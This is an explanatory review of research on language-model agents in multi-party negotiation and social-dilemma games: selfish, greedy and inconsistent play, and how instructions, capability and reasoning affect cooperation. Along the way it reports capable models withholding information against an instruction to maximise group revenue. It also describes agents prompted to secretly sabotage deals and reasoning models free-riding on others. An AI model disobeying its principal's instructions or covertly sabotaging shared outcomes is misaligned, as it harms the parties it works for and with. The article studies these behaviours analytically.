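# Selfish and inconsistent play by language models in multi-party negotiation

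## What counts as selfish or inconsistent play in a negotiation with many parties?

Multi-party negotiation is bargaining among three or more parties in which a deal needs the consent of all of them or a set number of them. People and organisations now use large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for some of this work. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) cites contract discussions and automated supplier negotiations as existing uses. A model in this role is an agent, and the person or organisation it bargains for is its principal.

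Some researchers report that language model agents hold out for too much and lose deals that everyone could have accepted. Others find agents that give too much away or vote against their own stated priorities. Judging any of these claims requires knowing what the deal was worth to each party and what each would have had without it. In a real negotiation, nobody knows both exactly. Many experiments therefore use a scorable game, a negotiation exercise in which each party has a private score for every option. An observer with all the score sheets can then calculate exactly what any deal is worth to each party.

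### The scorable game

The format began as a teaching exercise for people. *Scorable Games* (Susskind, 1985) described Harborco, in which six parties negotiate over a deepwater port. The developers need a licence, and according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Harborco* they get it only if at least four of the five other parties (environmentalists, labour unions, rival ports, a federal department and the state governor) support them. Fifty-five packages meet the minimum conditions for approval, but only nine satisfy all six parties. Some classroom groups never agree, and very few reach a unanimous deal, so people find the negotiation difficult too.

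*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapted the exercise for language models and was presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. In one version, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. The other parties are a ministry that would fund the project, the city's governor, a workers' union, neighbouring cities and an environmental group called the Green Alliance. They negotiate over five issues: the government grant (four options), the location (three), the environmental impact (three), compensation to the other cities (five) and hiring rules (four). That makes 720 possible deals. Each party scores a deal by adding up its own points for the five chosen options, to a maximum of 100. Agents may talk about their priorities but must keep the numbers secret. Trading is possible because the parties'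 priorities differ a lot. For example, compensation is worth up to 60 points to the neighbouring cities and nothing to the Green Alliance.

A party's BATNA, its best alternative to a negotiated agreement, is what it gets if there is no deal. Its threshold, the lowest score at which it should accept a deal, usually equals its BATNA. The threshold is 55 for Eventix, 65 for the ministry and 50 for the Green Alliance. A deal is feasible if it meets the thresholds of all the parties whose consent the rules require. In this game, that means at least five of the six parties, including Eventix and the ministry, which each hold a veto. About 55 of the 720 deals are feasible, and 12 of those meet all six thresholds.

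The published score sheets show how tight the margins are. One possible deal combines middling options: a £1.5 billion grant, a site partly offshore, precautions to protect seals and whales, £200 million in compensation, and two union jobs for every other job. Eventix gets 59 points and the ministry 74, and the cities, the governor and the union all clear their thresholds comfortably. The Green Alliance gets 47, three short of its threshold, but the deal passes without it. If the parties upgrade the environmental measures and cut compensation to £100 million, the Green Alliance gets 77, Eventix still has 57, the cities have 35 against a threshold of 31, and all six can sign.

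Eventix opens with its ideal deal. Then, over 24 rounds, one agent at a time backs an earlier deal or proposes another, seeing only the six most recent contributions. At the end, Eventix proposes an official deal, and a program checks it against the thresholds. The agents don't vote, so every success in this version is a feasible deal. In Sarker and colleagues' version, five parties vote on each proposal, and the first proposal to win four votes, including the proposer's own, becomes the agreement. An agent can vote for a deal below its own threshold, so the agreement rate (the share of games that end in a deal) measures different things in the two designs.

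Scoring details can also affect the results. Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reran the six-party experiments. They found that the original paper requires a deal to exceed each threshold, while the original code accepts one that equals it. They also found that the evaluation script lowers the lead company's threshold by 10 points in every game, although the prompt offers those points only as a bonus for unanimity. This enlarges the set of feasible deals and can inflate the success rates.

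### A game small enough to check by hand

Suppose a developer (A), a funder (B) and local residents (C) must settle two issues: whether a project is large or small, and whether compensation is low or high. All three have a threshold of 55. A scores a large project 60 and a small one 20, low compensation 40 and high 10. B scores large 30, small 60, low 40, high 30. C scores large 10, small 50, low 0, high 50. There are only four possible deals:

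| Deal | Developer A | Funder B | Residents C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, low | 100 | 70 | 10 | 180 |
| Large, high | 70 | 60 | 60 | 190 |
| Small, low | 60 | 100 | 50 | 210 |
| Small, high | 30 | 90 | 100 | 220 |

If all three parties must consent, none can get its favourite deal, because each favourite leaves another party below its minimum. A prefers large/low, which gives C only 10 points. B prefers small/low, which leaves C five points short. C prefers small/high, which gives A only 30 points. The only feasible deal is large/high, which is the worst of the four for B.

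If the rule changes so that only A and B need to agree, three deals become feasible, and two of them leave C worse off than no deal would. If A and B choose one of those two, they break no rule and their agents serve their principals well, but the residents would still call the choice selfish.

The deal with the highest total score is not necessarily acceptable to every party either. Small/high has the highest total, but an agent that signed it for A would leave A 25 points worse off than if it had walked away. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues compare deals by three measures of group welfare: the sum of the scores, the lowest single score, and the product of the scores. In this game, small/high is best by the sum, large/high by the lowest score, and small/low by the product. Only the lowest-score measure favors the deal that all three parties can accept, and it does so because their thresholds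 happen to be equal.

### What a third party changes

In two-party bargaining, either side can prevent a deal, but with three parties, two may be able to agree without the third. In a classroom exercise in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Related Resources*, three organisations can share 121 points if they all agree, while any two can share a smaller total and leave the third with nothing. A party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement (BATNA) therefore depends on who else might team up, and the Program on Negotiation's *What Is Multiparty Negotiation?* advises negotiators to keep recalculating it as coalitions form.

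Coalitions of this kind may not last because, as the lecture slides in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Multiparty Negotiations* explain, the excluded party can offer one member of the pair something better. The developer, funder and residents are an extreme case if any two of them can pass a deal, since for every deal some pair prefers another. Suppose A and B settle on large/low. C offers B small/high, and both gain. A wins B back with small/low. C then offers A large/high, which both prefer. But A and B both prefer large/low, the deal they started with. An agent that keeps switching partners in such a game may therefore be reasoning soundly.

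Blocking is the opposite of exclusion. Tufts Magazine distinguishes a winning coalition, formed to get a favourable decision, from a blocking coalition, formed to prevent a bad one. In the Aberdeen game, Eventix and the ministry can each block a deal alone, and any two of the other four parties can block one together. In the five-party game of Sarker and colleagues, a lone saboteur can block only if at least one honest party also votes no. Blocking is often the only power a weak party has, and refusal by itself is poor evidence of selfishness. For example, residents who vote down a deal worth 10 points to them are rejecting it because it falls below their threshold.

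Extra parties can also change whether any deal is possible. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, argued that adding or removing parties can create, enlarge or destroy the zone of possible agreement. For example, giving C a veto reduces the number of feasible deals between A and B from three to one. Abdelnabi and colleagues saw this effect in practice when they removed players from their game. The language model GPT-4 reached deals that suited everyone in 33% of six-player games and 90% of three-player games.

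### Loyalty, greed and giving too much away

Abdelnabi and colleagues write an agent's aim as a weighted sum. For party i, the value of a deal π is

f(π) = w_i·S_i(π) + Σ w_j·S*_j(π)

where the sum runs over all the other parties j. S_i is the agent's own score for the deal. S*_j is its estimate of party j's score, which it has to guess because the score sheets are secret. The weights w set how much each party's score counts, and the agent looks for the deal with the highest f among those that clear its own threshold. The models never see this formula. The researchers turn the weights into verbal instructions.

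A compromising agent gives its own score no more weight than anyone else's. A greedy agent is told to maximise its own score while still seeking a deal, and it gives its own score far more weight. A blocking agent, which papers call adversarial, secretly prefers no deal. It also weights its own score heavily, and in one variant it gives a chosen victim's score a negative weight. Its prompt awards it 150 points if the talks collapse, more than it could get from any deal, so its sabotage is consistent with its scores.

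If the developer, A, has correct estimates, everyone must consent, and all the weights in the formula are 1, A proposes small/low. That deal has the highest total among those A can accept, but the residents reject it. If A's own weight is raised above 1.75, A proposes large/low instead, which is even worse for the residents. The one feasible deal is large/high. No weight on A's own score produces it as long as B and C count equally, but a weight of more than 3 on the residents does. A failed negotiation is therefore not proof of greed, because the formula has a term for how much the others gain but none for their thresholds. An agent can be as generous as the compromising setting requires and still propose a deal that cannot pass.

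Three sorts of conduct need separating:

- **Loyalty to a principal.** A cares more about its own score than about the others', works out what the residents need, and settles for large/high at 70. Putting one's principal first is the job, and there is nothing wrong with it.
- **Greed that loses the deal.** A insists on large/low until time runs out and everyone falls back on 55. This costs the other two 5 points each, and it costs A's own principal 15. Those amounts are the surplus each party gave up, meaning what it would have gained over having no deal.
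- **Excessive concession.** A signs small/high for 30 points. There is a milder form that is harder to spot. Where only A and B need to agree, A might accept small/low for 60 although B would also have accepted large/low, worth 100 to A. The deal clears A's threshold and counts as a success in the agreement rate, and the principal has still lost 40 points.

"Selfish" best describes the greedy case. It can also describe, in a moral sense, a loyal agent whose gain comes at the expense of a party with no say, as when A and B shut out the residents. In a social dilemma, where each player gains by not cooperating but all would be better off if everyone cooperated, "selfish" usually means free-riding, which is benefiting from others' contributions without contributing.

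It takes more than one game to tell greed from honest error, because an agent may lose a deal simply by guessing wrong about the other parties. GPT-4 agents that had only their own briefing to go on guessed the other parties' preferred options correctly 61% of the time. Scoring also affects what players aim for. Susskind considered scorable games limited because players try to score well by reaching an agreement, whereas in real negotiations personal benefit is a strong motive.

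### Four kinds of inconsistency

Inconsistency is a separate fault from greed. An agent is inconsistent when its actions don't match something that should constrain them, and a greedy agent can still be perfectly consistent.

An agent is most plainly inconsistent with its own scores when it proposes or accepts a deal below its minimum threshold. Abdelnabi and colleagues count such proposals as "wrong deals", but some are hard to classify. In one of their transcripts, a GPT-4 agent for Eventix, with a minimum of 55, calculated that its planned deal was worth 49, noted that this was too low, and proposed it anyway because it might reach 59. The reasoning is muddled, but on the score sheets published for that scenario, all five other parties would have cleared their thresholds, and the 10-point bonus for unanimity would have brought Eventix to 59. A simple count of wrong deals does not distinguish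 an arithmetic mistake from a gamble that happens to be sound.

An agent can also be inconsistent with its promises, agreeing to one thing and then proposing or voting for another. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024), GPT-4 checked other models' messages for lies about what an item was worth to the player, offers that were impossible given the available items, and proposals that contradicted what the players had already agreed. Only the contradictory proposals are broken promises. Lying about one's values is bluffing, and MIT OpenCourseWare notes that Harborco players who reveal their true interests do not necessarily do better than those who bluff. Not every change of mind is a breach, either. Sarker and colleagues give agents an example of bad conduct to record, which is reversing an explicit endorsement without explanation.

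It is harder to show that an agent is acting inconsistently with its beliefs about others. In the study by Sarker and colleagues, each agent keeps a private trust score for each counterpart and carries it from one game to the next. Sometimes an agent rated a proposer as trustworthy and received an offer above its own threshold, but still voted no alongside the saboteur, and the deal failed. That could be ordinary hard bargaining, so the researchers gave the same model the same trust scores with new instructions on how to use them. If agreements become more common under the new instructions, the agent had not been using useful knowledge it already had. The researchers call the resulting loss of agreements the trust–agreement gap.

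Finally, an agent may act differently across repeated games or wordings when nothing relevant has changed. *The Multi-Agent Minefield* presented dilemmas both as a story about a climate summit and as explicit payoffs, and the models acted more selfishly when given the payoffs. Some variation is not a fault, because language models usually generate text with some randomness, and an agent should treat a party that wrecked the last negotiation differently in the next one. A fair comparison therefore keeps the scores, the rules and the relevant history the same.

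### Social scaffolding

Social scaffolding means anything added from outside the model to support cooperation. It can be an instruction to compromise or to consider what the others want before making an offer, a record of past conduct like the trust scores, or a binding rule such as a voting procedure or a contract with penalties for betrayal. Training that makes a model more cooperative doesn't count, because it changes the model itself.

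The term is not established. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (Hwang, Choi and Lee, 2026) uses it for the make-up of a team of agents and how its members depend on each other. The paper borrows "scaffolding" from developmental psychology, where it means the support that a learner's surroundings provide and later withdraw. The "agentic scaffolding" in *PieArena* (2026), a negotiation benchmark, is different because it helps an agent keep track of the talks and plan its own strategy, which does not necessarily make it more cooperative.

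Scaffolding is easy to overlook when it is part of the standard set-up. In the default six-party game, each agent is told that any deal above its threshold is better than no deal, and then reads, "You are very open to any compromise to achieve that." The most successful prompt also includes an instruction to infer the other parties' preferences. Jiang and Akçakır (2025), in *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, object that many studies explicitly instruct models to cooperate, whereas people bring their own habits of cooperation to a negotiation. A high success rate under such a prompt is evidence of how a model behaves when asked to compromise, and a separate experiment is needed to test how it behaves without that instruction.

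## Do language models cooperate when nobody tells them to?

In a separate experiment, Jiang and Akçakır had agents role-play negotiations in which each party had a BATNA, sometimes with an explicit instruction to cooperate and sometimes without one. Without the instruction, the success rate was 50–80% lower. It was also 50–60% below the human results in past studies.

This is the most direct evidence that models negotiate badly with each other unless someone tells them to cooperate, but it is thin. The whole publication is a one-page abstract from the Cognitive Science Society's 2025 conference. It omits the models used, the number of negotiations, and the human studies used for comparison. "Success" could mean any agreement or only a feasible deal. The main figure, a 50–80% drop in success, could be a relative drop or a drop in percentage points. If agents with the instruction succeeded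 80% of the time, those without it would succeed 16–40% of the time on the first reading and 0–30% on the second. The effect is large either way, but the abstract doesn't give enough detail to repeat the experiment.

Jiang and Akçakır also tried to encourage cooperation indirectly, by giving the agents personality traits. Agreeableness had a marginal influence and the other traits had no systematic effect. Earlier results were more promising. Huang and Hadfi, in *How Personality Traits Influence Negotiation Outcomes?*, found that agents with assigned traits could reproduce patterns from human bargaining. *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games* (2024) also found, in 1,500 simulated negotiations, that traits made a difference. These results are compatible, since a trait may change how an agent bargains, or how much it gets, without making a deal more likely. But if the goal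 is to get a group of agents to agree, giving them agreeable personalities looks like a poor substitute for asking them to compromise.

### Three different instructions

Claims about a "selfish default" draw on experiments that gave agents very different instructions. Some researchers state no goal, so the prompt contains only the rules and a request for a move. Others tell each agent to maximise its own points, and some ask for compromise, as Abdelnabi and colleagues do in their standard six-party game.

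Only a prompt with no stated goal can show how a model behaves by default. A model told to maximise its points or to compromise may simply be following instructions when it does so. Much of the dispute over whether models are selfish comes from comparing results from these different prompts as if they measured the same thing.

A model told to maximise its own points should defect in a one-shot social dilemma, but in a negotiation it should usually make a deal. The developer in the earlier example held out too long and lost its own principal 15 points, so it played badly even by a selfish standard.

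### "Maximise your own points"

The clearest results under this instruction come from Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*. Before testing whether contracts and other mechanisms could bring about cooperation, they measured how models play without any. They used six set-ups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models played four social dilemmas, once each, against every combination of opponents:

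- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.
- **Public goods game.** Each of three players can contribute, which costs the contributor 1 point and pays half a point to everyone, including the contributor. If all three contribute, each ends up with 1.5 points. If none do, each has 1.
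- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both get that many points. Otherwise, the player with the lower number gets 2 more than that number, and the other gets 2 less. Both would do well at 5, but each gains by undercutting the other, and the logic runs all the way down to 2.
- **Trust game.** One player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the returns. Investing and sharing gives both 10 points. If the second player keeps everything, it gets 20 and the investor gets nothing.

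Each prompt gave the agent the objective of maximising its total points. The moves had neutral names such as A0 and A1, so the names did not reveal which move was cooperative.

The recent models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. GPT-4o, from 2024, cooperated about half the time in three of the games but free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game. The average payoff was 0.072 on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

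Even that 7% overstates how often the recent models cooperated, because GPT-4o probably supplied almost all the cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates loses one point and gives the other player two. If GPT-4o cooperated half the time and the other five set-ups never did, the average payoff would be 1.08 points. The actual average was 1.10. The same calculation for the public goods game, with GPT-4o contributing 20% of the time, gives 1.017, which matches the published average. Cooperating also lowered GPT-4o's own payoff, which averaged −0.13 across the four games on the same scale, worse than if everyone had defected.

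The finding also holds for other models. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) covered nine, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. In the ordinary one-shot prisoner's dilemma, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes models as "surprisingly cooperative" in the prisoner's dilemma. This doesn't necessarily contradict the findings of selfish play, because the experiments it cites include 100-round games with much older models (Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5). Cooperation can also benefit a player in a repeated game, because the other player can punish a defector in the next round.

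### Selfishness or obedience?

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns a point more whatever the other player does. *CoopEval* includes a transcript in which Gemini 3 Flash works this out. With p as its own probability of cooperating and q as the other player's, its expected payoff is

p·2q + (1 − p)(2q + 1) = 2q + 1 − p

The agent can't control q, so it sets p to zero. The algebra is correct, and so is the choice given the instruction, because cooperating here would mean disobeying its principal.

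Tewolde and colleagues gave this instruction deliberately. Game theory assumes that the payoffs capture everything a player cares about, and without that assumption the game might not be a dilemma. The instruction is reasonable for testing whether mechanisms can produce cooperation among agents that pursue only their own gain, but it means the baseline can't show what the models would do without it. Only a few explanations, all from Gemini with reasoning, gave group welfare or trust as a reason to cooperate, but the prompt gave the agents no reason to care about either.

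GPT-4o's cooperation is no better as evidence of kindness, because some of it may have been bad play. Tewolde and colleagues found cases in which the model recognised that one action was dominant but still submitted a random mixture of actions to "stay unpredictable".

Some models also failed to cooperate in a stag hunt, a game in which cooperation can serve a player's own interests. Both players do best by hunting the stag together, and neither gains by abandoning a partner who does so, but each risks the other not turning up. Under the same own-points instruction, the models averaged 3.67 points out of a possible 5, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o regularly failed to settle on the better outcome. Greed can't explain those losses, because the players would have earned more by cooperating. Caution about the other player, or weak reasoning, is a better explanation.

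It matters a lot to a principal whether an agent defects because it was instructed to or because the model is disposed to. The principal can easily fix the first by changing the instruction, but a new instruction may not be enough to fix the second. For the other players in that game, the damage is the same either way.

To tell the two apart, researchers have to give the agents a different order and check whether they follow it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) used a task in which agents needed information from one another. Senders lost nothing by passing it on, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue, so an obedient agent should share whenever another agent asks. Several capable models withheld information anyway. Obedience therefore can't fully explain their behaviour, but "selfish" is an odd description too, because the agents gained nothing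 by withholding.

### Changing the instruction within one game

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) best tests what the instruction does, because it varies the instruction while keeping the game and the models the same. Six copies of one model each start with 40 units. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep whatever they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a known probability. An equal split of the target is 20 units each, or 2 per round.

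The most revealing case is when the probability of catastrophe is zero, because a player who contributes then loses units and helps nobody.

The basic prompt stated no goal for the player, but it did describe the pool as a "climate account" and told the group that it "must" reach the target. A neutral version replaced such phrases with plain ones. A third version kept the neutral wording and added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff". These are the average contributions per player, out of 40, when there was no risk:

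| Model | No goal, climate wording | No goal, neutral wording | Own payoff only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

With no stated goal, four of the five models contributed roughly an equal share or more while getting nothing in return. Removing the moral language from the prompt made little difference. Adding one sentence about the player's own payoff reduced the contributions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite to almost zero and cut Qwen3-235B's by about three quarters. Testing these three models only with that sentence in the prompt would wrongly suggest that they are selfish by default.

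Calling the models altruistic would be just as wrong, since contributing to a pool that protects nothing benefits no one. Huynh and colleagues call this behaviour a default, a term they use for the pattern and not for the reasoning behind it. One explanation they suggest is that an equal split is an obvious answer, which a model can work out from the target and the number of rounds. Deleting the two phrases that hinted at an equal split didn't reduce any model's contributions in the games with risk.

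The results at higher risk support this interpretation. In the original experiment with people, groups reached the target in half of the games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Under the basic prompt, however, four of the five models contributed about the same amount at every level of risk above zero.

The own-payoff instruction changed cooperation less than one might expect. At 90% risk, a player who wants only cash has good reason to pay an equal share. If everyone pays, each keeps 20 units for certain, and if nobody pays, each keeps an average of 4. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna all contributed about 20, which was compatible with the instruction. At 10% risk, a player keeps more if nobody pays, an average of 36 units rather than 20. GPT-5.6 Luna cut its contribution to 7.7, but Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still paid about 20, despite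 the instruction that only their own cash mattered. Very strong risk aversion could explain this. If it doesn't, these two models acted less selfishly than they were instructed to.

Huynh and colleagues tested only one wording of the own-payoff sentence. They ran only ten games for each model at each level of risk, all among copies of the same model. They also did not test telling players to maximise the group's payoff. Perhaps any clearly stated goal would have stopped the pointless contributions by prompting the models to work out what contributing achieves.

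In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Claude Haiku 4.5 defects essentially every time in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In this game, with no goal stated, it gives away half its money and gets nothing in return. Both the games and the prompts differ, so the contrast doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction, but it does show that a single experiment can establish little about whether a model is selfish.

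### An older case: the shared lake

The instructions in another well-known study also undermine its apparent evidence of greed. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced a simulation called GovSim, in which five agents share a resource. In one version, they fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining stock doubles, up to 100 tons, but collapses for good if it falls below 5 tons. Two other versions replace the lake with a pasture or a river.

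Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models. Most of them destroyed the resource within the first month or two. The best, GPT-4o, kept it going for the full twelve months in 53% of runs.

The researchers designed the prompts to avoid pushing the agents towards either cooperation or greed, but the rules for the lake state that each fisherman's goal is to "optimize his income in the long run". GovSim therefore belongs with the experiments in which agents are told to look after themselves, although here self-interest gives the group a strong reason to limit its catch. Five fishermen who each take 10 tons a month get 120 tons apiece over the year. If they empty the lake in the first month, they average 20. Each could still gain by taking a little extra while the others show restraint, but a group that empties the lake at once does badly even if its members care only about their own income.

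Piatti and colleagues blamed poor foresight. When they asked models on their own how much to harvest, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. Scores on this test correlated strongly with how long the models kept the resource alive (R² = 0.92). Stronger models tend to be better at many things at once, so the correlation doesn't prove that foresight was the cause, but poor foresight fits the arithmetic of the lake better than greed does.

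When a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare, GPT-4o's survival rate fell from 53% to 33%. That is a drop from eight successes to five in 15 runs, five for each of three versions, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) later reran the fishing version with most of the original models, three times per set-up. It confirmed that large models could sustain the fish stock and that small ones failed without extra help. DeepSeek-V3, which was new at the time, did about as well as GPT-4-turbo. All these models are now old, so GovSim's low survival rates are a poor guide to how current models would do.

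### Differences that instructions don't explain

Instructions strongly affect how much models cooperate, but models also differ under the same instruction. In the game with no risk, GPT-5.6 Luna contributed almost nothing and Grok 4.20 almost everything, whichever prompt they had. Grok is an extreme case of a model giving too much away, and telling it to care only about its own cash barely changed what it contributed.

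Other researchers have found similar differences. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), agents chose moves that could help or harm themselves and the wider group. The models split into egoistic and altruistic types, and the split persisted across all the prompts in the study. The paper concludes that these tendencies are intrinsic to the models. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) reports a comparable result for the centipede game, in which players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share and end the game or pass and let it continue. The choice of model affected play more than the version of the game or the prompt did.

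However, whether a model's behavior looks stable across prompts depends on which prompts the researchers try. If Huynh and colleagues had stopped after rewording the climate language, they too could have concluded that the contributions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite were fixed traits. The sentence about the player's own payoff changed those two models' contributions, but not Grok 4.20's. A principal who wants to know what an agent will do therefore has to test the agent's model with the instruction it will receive.

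## Do more capable models negotiate more selfishly?

Differences in capability may explain why models behave differently under the same instruction, and some researchers have concluded that smarter models are more selfish. That conclusion conflates three possibilities. A more capable model might be less willing to help others when doing so leaves it worse off. It might find better deals, which can benefit everyone. Or it might win a larger share of a deal for its own principal, leaving less for the other parties. There is some evidence for all three, but it is uneven.

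Researchers also measure capability in different ways, using whether a model reasons before answering, its place in a company's range of models, or its rating on a public leaderboard.

### Reasoning and giving

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) used a one-shot public goods game with no goal stated in the prompt. Four players each start with 100 points and either keep them or put them into a pot, which is doubled and split evenly. A contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points, but if all four contribute, each ends up with 200.

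GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly, but in 33 when it had to write out 15 steps of reasoning first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 57.7%. The one chain of reasoning shown in the paper ends with the step "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", a goal the model added while reasoning, since nobody had told it to look after itself.

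Li and Shirado then compared models from four companies with and without reasoning. They added a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which the model decides how much of its 100 points to give to a partner who has none.

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods: contributed | Dictator game: share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
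| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

Every figure falls, but by very different amounts. GPT-4o and o1 are separate models, and their training may differ in ways unrelated to reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a better comparison because it is one model with reasoning switched on, and it still cooperated almost every time in the first two games. But GPT-4o with reasoning prompts is also one model, and its contributions fell by about two thirds. So reasoning can make a model much less cooperative, but does not always do so. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, which covers over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models, also reports large differences between model families. Some families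 responded in opposite ways to identical instructions about "rationality".

Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o and o1 play together in groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o agents earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. These figures seem to be the whole group's gain compared with every player keeping everything, because each contribution adds a net 100 points and four players can therefore gain at most 4,000 in ten rounds.

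In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it. But GPT-4o contributed less as the rounds went on, and groups with more o1 agents earned less overall. A principal who compares its agent only with the others in the group would therefore prefer o1, but if every principal chose o1, they would all earn less.

### When agents can punish free-riders

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds. In each round, each agent chose one of two institutions and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that institution's pool. The game multiplied each pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the institution's members. One institution also let members reward or punish each other from a separate budget of 20 tokens. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token,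 and a token spent on a punishment took away three.

In the institution with sanctions, if nobody spends tokens on sanctions, each agent ends the round with 52 tokens when everyone contributes everything and 40 when nobody contributes. In the original experiment with people, the average contribution was 18.3 tokens. In the table, an agent is free-riding if it contributed five tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose sanctions |
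|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 98% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |

The four models without built-in reasoning contributed more than all the reasoning models, and o1-mini's contributions eventually collapsed to zero. But o3-mini's average contribution rose as it reasoned more. At the low and medium settings, its agents mostly stuck to a fixed contribution of around ten tokens, which looks more like rigidity than greed. At the high setting, they contributed more but earned only 37 tokens a round, less than they would have earned if nobody had contributed. Only punishment can bring average earnings that low,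 so these agents were losing their gains by fining each other. That result and o1-preview's each come from a single run, while the others are averages of five.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave the agents no goal, but they showed each agent its cumulative payoff and asked it to "reason deeply about the best strategy". The sample history in the paper also includes the agent's rank. A model that is good at picking up hints might reasonably infer that it is supposed to win.

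Some agents may also have cooperated by mistake. One Llama agent justified contributing all 20 tokens as a way to "maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, my own payoff". This reasoning is wrong, because in a group of seven, a contributed token returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens, to the agent that gave it. The agent also hoped to attract rewards, which is a sounder reason. A model that calculates the return correctly has one less reason to contribute, so part of the apparent decline in generosity could be due to fewer such errors.

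### Newer models defect without reasoning too

Turning off reasoning, the remedy these experiments suggest, may not stop models from defecting. In the baseline results of Tewolde and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash defected in one-shot dilemmas with or without reasoning, and a Qwen3 model that isn't a reasoning model also defected. They speculate that developers now train all their models on text written by earlier reasoning models. If so, a model could learn the conclusions of that reasoning and defect without reasoning itself. Nobody has tested this by training otherwise identical models with and without such text.

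The comparison with the older studies is also weaker than it looks, because Li and Shirado gave the models no goal, whereas Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points. The older GPT-4o might also have defected more under that instruction, although it still cooperated more than the newer models did. Of the two non-reasoning models, only Gemini answered without explaining itself, because the prompt asked Qwen3 to reason step by step. Gemini is therefore the only evidence in that study that a model can defect without writing out any reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 also did so in Li and Shirado's study, where it cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas with no reasoning and no stated goal.

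Two of the recent models in Huynh and colleagues' climate game gave money away for nothing in return until the prompt told them to care only about their own payoff. This suggests an explanation other than growing selfishness: more capable models may be better at working out which action serves a goal, whether the prompt states the goal or they infer it. That skill would produce more defection in one-shot dilemmas but better deals in negotiations.

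### Stronger models waste less of a deal's value

Results from negotiations fit that prediction. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models, varying the agents' capability, their number (up to ten) and how strongly their interests conflicted. The agents divided up items, bargained over the terms of a treaty, or decided together which public projects to pay for. The researchers measured capability mainly by Elo rating on LMArena, where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. As capability rose, the agents captured more of the value available to them jointly.

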